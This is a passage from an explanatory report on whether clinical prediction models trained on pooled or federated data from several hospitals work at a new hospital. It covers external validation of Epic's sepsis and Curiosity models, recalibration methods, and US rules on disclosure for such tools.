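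For comparison, the researchers trained two ordinary models, logistic regression and LightGBM, directly on the events in each record. LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives average AUROCs across the outcomes and sites.

| Model | Trained at the same site | Trained at another site | Loss on transfer | Trained on all three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
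| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.776 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.795 |
| Generative model, one pass through the data | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.800 |
| Generative model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.816 |

The generative model lost much less on transfer than LightGBM (0.025 compared with 0.079), but this comparison may overstate its advantage. From the methods section, it appears that the team refitted the final logistic regression at each test site, using that site's own patients and outcomes. If so, the transferred generative model was adjusted to local data while the transferred LightGBM model was not, and a hospital without outcome data could not expect so small a loss.

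#### What pooling and federation added

Training on all three sites raised the generative model's average AUROC from 0.810 to 0.816. The gain was 0.004 in Chicago, 0.009 at Northwestern and 0.003 in Boston. LightGBM gained 0.011 at Northwestern but lost 0.003 at each of the other two. All three sites were in the training data, so these figures measure the effect of pooling on hospitals that contributed records, not on a new hospital.

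Burkhart and colleagues tested federated training with the one-pass model. Depending on the site, federated averaging gave an AUROC 0.011 to 0.024 below that of centralised training, and the version with momentum was 0.010 to 0.019 below. They reasonably call these results close to centralised training, but centralised training had raised the one-pass model's AUROC by only 0.013 on average, so federated training lost roughly all of that gain. Compared with each site's own model, the momentum version's AUROC was 0.001 higher in Chicago, 0.002 lower at Northwestern and 0.008 lower in Boston.

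The method of combining updates mattered far more than the choice between federation and pooling. FedAdam, which adapts the size of each change to the shared model, scored 0.132 to 0.168 below centralised training. The number of rounds mattered less. The average AUROC was 0.767 after one round, 0.779 after five, and 0.781 after both 10 and 50.

#### When a hospital has few patients

In the comparison most useful to a new hospital, the team trained a federated model at two sites and tested it at the third against models trained on increasing numbers of the third site's own patients. The federated model was generally better when the third site had little data. Local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples, though the exact number depended on the site and the measure.

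By that standard, the rural hospital, with 300 kidney patients, should use a shared model, while the city hospital, with 4,000, might do as well with one trained only on its own records. The threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from intensive care data. The number of patients who have the outcome also matters, and many of the study's outcomes were more common than kidney failure is among these hospitals' kidney patients.

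The study also covers only one design of generative model and three large American health systems, too few to test whether training on ten hospitals would make a model work better in a new one than training on two. The team took its list of events and the boundaries between high and low values from the Boston data, so both may have suited Boston better than the other sites.

### Testing on a database left out of training

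Two studies come closer to testing whether data from more hospitals helps at a new one. They held out a whole database and compared models trained on one of the others with models that drew on several.

In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict death, sudden kidney injury and sepsis. They used 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases: two American (eICU and MIMIC-IV), one Dutch and one Swiss. At the hospitals where they were trained, the networks had AUROCs of 0.838–0.869 for death, 0.823–0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749–0.824 for sepsis. At other hospitals, the AUROC sometimes fell by as much as 0.2.

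Networks trained on three databases and tested on the fourth did roughly as well as the best network trained on only one. A hospital rarely knows beforehand which single source would suit it best, so a pooled model helps it avoid a bad choice. But the pool must include a hospital like the new one. The researchers conclude that good performance still depended on having "compatible hospitals" in the training data.

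Their 2023 preprint, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, reports that a model trained on the other three databases scored only 0.683 for kidney injury on the Swiss data. The team tried five training methods designed to favour patterns that hold at every hospital, and none helped consistently. One raised the Swiss score to 0.754 but lowered the eICU score from 0.804 to 0.656.

Pooled models also often overestimated patients' risks, so a hospital might have to recalibrate them. The share of patients who died in intensive care ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in the Dutch database, so a risk estimate learned in one place can easily be wrong in another.

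The preprint also shows how a transferred model can look better than it is. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on that dataset. The eICU model scored higher on MIMIC-IV because sepsis was easier to predict in that dataset's Boston patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend also training a local model, where there are enough patients, to show what score was possible.

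This study need not contradict the good results from eICU in 2018. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that because the eICU data came from 208 hospitals, nearly every test hospital may have had a close match in the training data.

#### Combining finished models

Reps and colleagues tried a simpler method that requires no repeated exchange of parameters. They used four American insurance databases and one EHR database, all in OMOP format. From each, they took up to 500,000 patients who had started treatment for depression. They then trained a separate logistic regression in each database for each of 21 outcomes in the following year, such as a stroke or a fracture. Finally, they combined the models from four databases and tested the result on the fifth.

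The simplest combination is the average. If four models give a woman risks of 4%, 6%, 5% and 9% for a fracture, the combined risk is 6%. Another option gives more weight to models that did well on their own data:

weight of a model = (its AUROC − 0.5) / (the sum of AUROC − 0.5 over all the models)

Two models with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.60 would get weights of 0.30/0.40 = 75% and 0.10/0.40 = 25%. A model that scores well at the hospital where it was trained may not suit the new hospital's patients, so the team also tried weights based on how similar the two groups of patients were.

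These weighted combinations generally ranked patients in the unseen database better than single models did, and their results varied less. A more elaborate method, which trains another model to combine the predictions, ranked patients poorly when the new database had few known outcomes to learn from. Calibration was consistently poor for both single and combined models. The databases are much larger and broader than a hospital's records, so combining models from three hospitals might not give the same benefit.

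### Adapting a shared model

A new hospital can start with the shared model and continue training it on local patients. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* distinguishes between methods that use data from the place where doctors will apply the model and methods aimed at many possible places. Using data from a particular place helps a model transfer to that place.

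Guo and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 with a health-record model trained at Stanford Medicine. Burkhart and colleagues report that Guo's team moved the model to Beth Israel Deaconess and a children's hospital in Toronto. After further training on local records, it quickly matched the best performance that local training could achieve.

*Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, a study of intensive care patients, gives a direct comparison. The researchers first tested how well models trained on MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, could predict sepsis at another hospital four hours before it began.

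| Training data | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Target hospital only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Boston first, then the target hospital | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement over the Boston model came from using local data. Training on Boston's patients first added only 0.01 to the AUROC. Adaptation slightly improved the neural network's ranking of patients, as measured by AUROC, but lowered the accuracy of its yes-or-no predictions from 84% with local training to 78% at the cut-off the researchers used.

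### The largest pool: Cosmos and Curiosity

Curiosity is a family of generative event models that Epic trains on Cosmos, its pool of more than 300 million patients. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the newest version, which became available in August 2026. It has 4.3 billion parameters, about 56 times as many as the three-system model. The prepared data covered 191 million patients, including 49 million children. The team used 172 million for training and kept 19.1 million for testing.

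Curiosity predicts an outcome by simulating a patient's future many times. For a newly admitted patient, it might generate 60 possible continuations of the record. If the patient dies within 30 days in 15 of them, the predicted risk is 15/60 = 25%. One model can therefore predict many outcomes without separate training for each.

| Prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of entering hospital | 0.942 |
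| Death within a year of an outpatient visit | 0.921 |
| Death within 30 days of entering a hospice | 0.821 |
| Adult's return to hospital within 30 days of discharge | 0.799 |
| Sickle cell crisis within two years, adults | 0.915 |
| Sickle cell crisis within two years, children | 0.820–0.847 |

The previous version of Curiosity scored 0.772 on predicting returns to hospital, and a conventional model trained only for that task scored 0.719. The new version also cut the average error in predicting laboratory results by 18–46%. Across six new diagnoses in adults, its AUROC rose slightly for five and fell by 1.7% for asthma. The new version has more parameters, more kinds of data and a different training method, so the comparison cannot show how much the additional patients contributed.

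The researchers set out what they have not established:

- whether the model works in unfamiliar settings and workflows, and in later years
- whether its percentages are accurate at a particular hospital or for particular groups of patients
- how well it handles events of different frequencies
- how much it matters that they discarded simulations that never reached the end of the prediction period
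- whether using its predictions improves care

They add that Cosmos is missing some deaths outside hospital, and that the model cannot predict what would happen if a patient's treatment changed. Eleven of the 17 authors work for Epic, which has a commercial interest in the model's success, but they are frank about these limitations.

#### Why new patients are not a new hospital

The team split Cosmos by patient, not by hospital, so this was not an external validation. No test patient appeared in the training data, but thousands of other patients from the same hospital probably did, so the model could easily have learned that hospital's practices.

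The training data also overlapped in time with the tests of mortality prediction, since it ran until April 2025 and the tests used visits from 2022 and 2023. The model had therefore learned from other patients treated in the same years, whereas a hospital that installs it can only use it on patients who arrive after the training data ends.

An AUROC calculated across the whole network can also be higher because the model has learned to identify the hospital, as happened with hospitals A and B. If some hospitals admit much sicker patients, or record deaths more completely, a model that can identify those hospitals will rank patients better across the pool without ranking them better within any one hospital. The published averages do not show whether this happened.

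This kind of test is still informative for hospitals already in Cosmos, because their future patients will resemble the ones in the data. It is weaker evidence for a hospital outside the network, such as one that uses different software or is in another country. Epic could get stronger evidence by training a smaller version on 2,000 of Cosmos's 2,334 hospitals and testing it on the rest, as long as the training data excluded anyone who had also been a patient at a test hospital.

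Many smaller projects have the same weakness. Luo and Li pooled patients from four academic centres, trained on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%, with no centre held out. By contrast, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, describe how researchers trained Delphi-2M on 400,000 UK Biobank participants to predict more than 1,000 diseases, then tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing any parameters. Delphi-2M learned from far fewer people than Curiosity, but its test gives better evidence of whether a model trained in one health system works in another.

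### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because some test whether a hospital gains by adding other hospitals' data to its own, while others test whether a pooled model works in a new hospital.

| Study | Where the researchers tested the models | Effect of more sources |
|---|---|---|
| Compton and colleagues | Hospitals in the training data | Lower worst-group accuracy in 43% of comparisons |
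| Shen and colleagues | A hospital in the training data | Higher or lower AUROC, depending on the hospital added |
| Burkhart and colleagues | Sites in the training data | AUROC 0.006 higher on average |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | A database left out of training | About as good as the best single source |
| Reps and colleagues | A database left out of training | Generally better ranking than single models |

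The amount of local data explains much of the rest. Suppose the true rate of kidney failure is 2.5% at the rural hospital and 3% in the city. An estimate from 300 rural patients will typically be off by

√(0.025 × 0.975 / 300) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The rural hospital could borrow the city's estimate instead. With 4,000 patients, that estimate is typically off by only 0.27 points through chance, but it is also 0.5 points too high for rural patients. Its total error is

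√(0.27² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

The borrowed figure is better, even though it comes from different patients. If the rural hospital had 3,000 patients, the error in its own figure would fall to about 0.29 points, and that figure would be the better choice. Estimating the weights in a prediction model involves the same trade-off, so outside data help small hospitals most.

The result can reverse when the two populations are less similar. If the true rural rate were 1.5%, the city's figure would be off by about 1.5 points, while an estimate from 300 rural patients would be off by only 0.7. Shen and colleagues saw a comparable pattern, in which data from similar hospitals improved a model and data from dissimilar ones made it worse.

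The benefit also depends on the type of model. In the same experiments, a neural network that reads a patient's measurements in order improved slightly at hospital 443 even with data from the three least similar hospitals, while logistic regression did not. A flexible model may learn separate patterns for different hospitals, but it can also more easily learn to recognize which hospital a record came from.

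Finally, the answer depends on the measure. The combined models of Reps and colleagues did well on AUROC but were poorly calibrated. An AUROC for the whole pool can also hide how a model performs at each site. Reporting AUROC separately for each hospital would expose the model that could only distinguish hospital A from hospital B, because its AUROC would fall from 0.72 to 0.5 at both.

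## What should a hospital check before using a model built on pooled data?

A hospital should first ask how well the model performed at each site when that site's records were left out of training. It should then run the model on its own patients without showing doctors the predictions. If the model ranks patients well by risk but gives the wrong percentages, a simple correction may be enough. If it ranks them badly, the hospital has to retrain it or do without it.

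### Leaving out one site at a time

A single average over all sites can hide a hospital where the model fails. A team with records from five hospitals can avoid this by training the model on four and testing it on the fifth, then repeating until each hospital has been the test site once. Statisticians call this internal–external cross-validation. The team then trains the final model on all five.

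The three kidney hospitals have too few cases for this, so suppose that five larger hospitals build a similar model.

| Hospital left out | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 0.82 |
| B | 25,000 | 0.80 |
| C | 15,000 | 0.79 |
| D | 15,000 | 0.77 |
| E | 5,000 | 0.67 |

The patient-weighted average is 0.80, and Hospital E hardly affects it because it has only 5% of the patients. The average is 0.77 if every hospital counts equally. A sixth hospital couldn't tell from either figure that its own result could be as poor as E's.

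A prediction interval gives the range in which a new hospital's result would probably fall. The standard deviation of the five scores, which measures how widely they are spread, is 0.059. A simple 95% prediction interval is

0.77 ± 2.78 × 0.059 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.77 ± 0.18

or 0.59 to 0.95. The multiplier of 2.78 is large because five hospitals give only a rough idea of the spread. The more familiar confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.84, describes the average over all such hospitals, so it says little about any one of them. The calculation also assumes that the sixth hospital is the same sort of place as the other five. A more careful version would allow for some sites' scores being less precise than others.

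*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting death from Covid-19 that was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied far more. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, 65 occurred on average, but at a new site the number could range from 23 to 189.

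A hospital should ask for calibration results at each site as well as AUROC, though these may not be available. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a review of 78 external validation studies published in 2010, in which 68% of the studies did not report checking calibration and 46% had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

### The Epic sepsis model

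Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression that gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Epic had built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, but there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

University of Michigan researchers examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic, its developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

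With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Of these, 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

The two AUROCs differed mainly because each side defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not clinically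 meaningful.

#### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital would normally do. It also argued that their low threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

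A higher threshold would indeed have reduced the number of alerts, although a score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. It would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63 because it does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients could have benefited, but the model flagged about 38 stays for each of them.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Another Michigan study, described in the university's *Widely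 used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

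| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model outperformed the old one at every site. It still performed fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the thresholds differ so much between hospitals that no hospital should copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

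The last row of the table matters because the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. The researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, but a hospital still has to care for them. All four systems had retrained the model locally, so the results do not show how it performs without retraining. The study also did not measure whether alerts saved lives.

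Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. The group trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters, then ran it silently on 198,494 more. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same scores under three standard definitions of sepsis. A hospital comparing two vendors' results therefore has to check that both used the same definition.

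Even within one hospital group, a model's overall score can overstate how well it works for some patients. Under the definition used for training, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of those patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy to recognise as low risk.

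### Correcting the percentages

Recalibration changes a model's percentages but keeps its ranking of patients. It uses the logit of a risk, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The intercept, a, moves every risk up or down. The slope, b, pulls the risks closer together if it is below 1 and spreads them out if it is above 1. The hospital estimates both by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients, with the original model's logit as the only input.

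Suppose 20% of patients had the outcome at the hospitals that built the model, but only 10% do at the new hospital. If nothing else differs, b stays at 1 and

a = logit(10%) − logit(20%) = −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81

A patient with an old risk of 30% has a logit of −0.85. Adding −0.81 gives −1.66, or a risk of about 16%. Halving the old risk would give nearly the same answer here but would greatly underestimate the risk for the sickest patients. The formula turns an old risk of 90% into 80%, while halving gives 45%.

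"Nothing else differs" is a strong condition because it requires patients with the outcome to resemble those who had it at the original hospitals, and patients without the outcome to resemble those who did not have it there. Otherwise the slope may need to change too. The Covid-19 model had an average slope of 0.50, so its predictions were too extreme. Applying that slope without changing the intercept turns a predicted risk of 90% into 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% into 25%.

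Some teams plan for differences between hospitals before they test a model. *Study protocol*, a plan for a British study of women with symptoms of preterm labour, proposed measuring how much a model's performance varied between hospitals and adjusting only the model's intercept where necessary, for example in rural areas.

#### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration cannot improve poor ranking, because patients stay in the same order as long as b is positive. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that seemed to detect hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on age, sex and other personal details, as well as scanner model and scan urgency, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The model had relied heavily on these details, and changing a and b would not make it better at detecting fractures.

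Recalibration also cannot fix a variable that hospitals record differently. In a study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as taking hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, depending on which clinician examined them. Clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and some asked more thoroughly. A model that uses this variable could give the same woman a different risk depending on who examined her. Engineers also have to convert any result in the wrong unit before it reaches the model.

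### Options when a model falls short

| Option | When it makes sense | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Good ranking, wrong percentages | Ideally 100–200 patients with the outcome |
| Continue training the shared model | Fair ranking that local patterns could improve | Recent records with known outcomes, plus separate patients for testing |
| Train a local model | The shared model does not suit the hospital | Usually thousands of patients, with enough who had the outcome |
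| Do not use it | Poor ranking that retraining cannot fix, or no way to test it | Enough to show that it fails, if a test is possible |

The figure of 100 to 200 is a rule of thumb for external validation. Van Calster and colleagues apply it to the smaller of two groups, patients with the outcome and patients without it. Recalibration needs a similar number because a hospital must know its own outcome rate to correct the model's predictions. With 100 cases, chance could make the observed rate about 20% too high or too low. The rural hospital had six cases among 300 patients, so its true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%, and an intercept based on those six cases could make the predicted percentages less accurate.

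For the third option, the best available guide is that local intensive-care models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples. Whichever option the hospital chooses, it should test the resulting model on patients whose records it did not use for the adjustment.

### External validation or repeated local tests?

Researchers disagree about how much weight external validation deserves. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available rather than because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also depend on local routines, such as when doctors order tests. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model that predicts readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

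Under one proposal, each hospital would first test a model on its own past records. It would then run the model in silent mode, where the software stores its predictions and staff later compare them with what happened. The hospital would fine-tune the model on the data from this period and keep testing it after doctors start to use it.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever permanently validated, and they recommend a local test before use. But they want researchers to do more external validation across many sites, to show how much performance varies. They also object when journals demand a single external validation of every new model, because a team can pick a setting where its model looks good.

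Hospitals have good reason to test a model repeatedly, because models go out of date. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery. In data from Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not have noticed the growing gap.

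Once doctors act on a model's predictions, repeated testing can mislead the hospital because treatment changes the outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of kidney failure, and extra treatment prevents 10 of the 30 expected cases. The hospital sees a rate of 20% and concludes that the model overestimates risk. If it recalibrates the model and treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, the next 100 similar patients will not get the treatment that was working. Silent mode, in which doctors do not see the predictions, prevents this only until the model goes live.

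#### The burden on small hospitals

Small hospitals may never collect enough cases to check a model. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals (small hospitals that mostly serve rural areas) had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months under one definition, but only 19 under a stricter one. At that rate, they would need about 29 months to reach 100 cases under the stricter definition, and the model or the patients might have changed by then. The rural kidney hospital would need to follow about 5,000 patients for two years each.

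External validation should come first because it lets a hospital reject a weak model before paying to install it. A large hospital should then base its decision on its own silent test. Small hospitals could test a model together through a federated network, each sending its predicted and actual case counts. The combined result would show how the model performs across small hospitals, though it could still perform differently at any one of them. Even the smallest hospital can check that units and codes arrive correctly.

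Health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study of American hospitals by Nong and others. Hospitals also do not always act on results published elsewhere. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original Epic model.

### What regulators and reporting standards require

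TRIPOD+AI is the 2024 reporting checklist that Gibson and colleagues applied to the Kaggle datasets. Mansmann, of LMU Munich, explains that it also requires researchers to define the patients, setting and methods clearly, refer to competing models and justify building a new one. A companion guideline, TRIPOD-Cluster, covers models built or tested on data from several sites. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* quotes one of its examples, a model that generally performed well but predicted the average risk less accurately in Parma, Rotterdam and a group of smaller hospitals. These guidelines help a hospital find such results in a paper, but they don't set a minimum accuracy.

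The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device and expects manufacturers to show that it is safe and effective for its intended use. But a 2016 law excludes some software that advises doctors if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that many of the prediction tools built into EHR software fall outside FDA device review.

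#### The disclosure rule

A separate US rule has applied to many of those tools since January 2025. It covers federally certified EHR software, which more than 96% of American hospitals use, according to the National Law Review. If the software offers a prediction tool, the software's developer must give users 31 facts about the tool. These include who built and paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how it was tested and how the developer will monitor it. The developer must also manage the tool's risks.

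The government has decided to drop both requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed the change in December 2025 as part of a wider deregulation. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still abolishes the AI disclosures. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so developers must comply until then.

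ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it. The first point is probably true, but some commenters replied that the disclosures were mainly for the staff who buy and monitor software. The third point is weaker, because the FDA does not review many of these tools.

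Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. The kidney team's fourth hospital could also ask for each site's results from a model trained without that site's data, and for the right to run the model silently before paying in full. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital will usually have less bargaining power, even though it has the most trouble testing a model itself.
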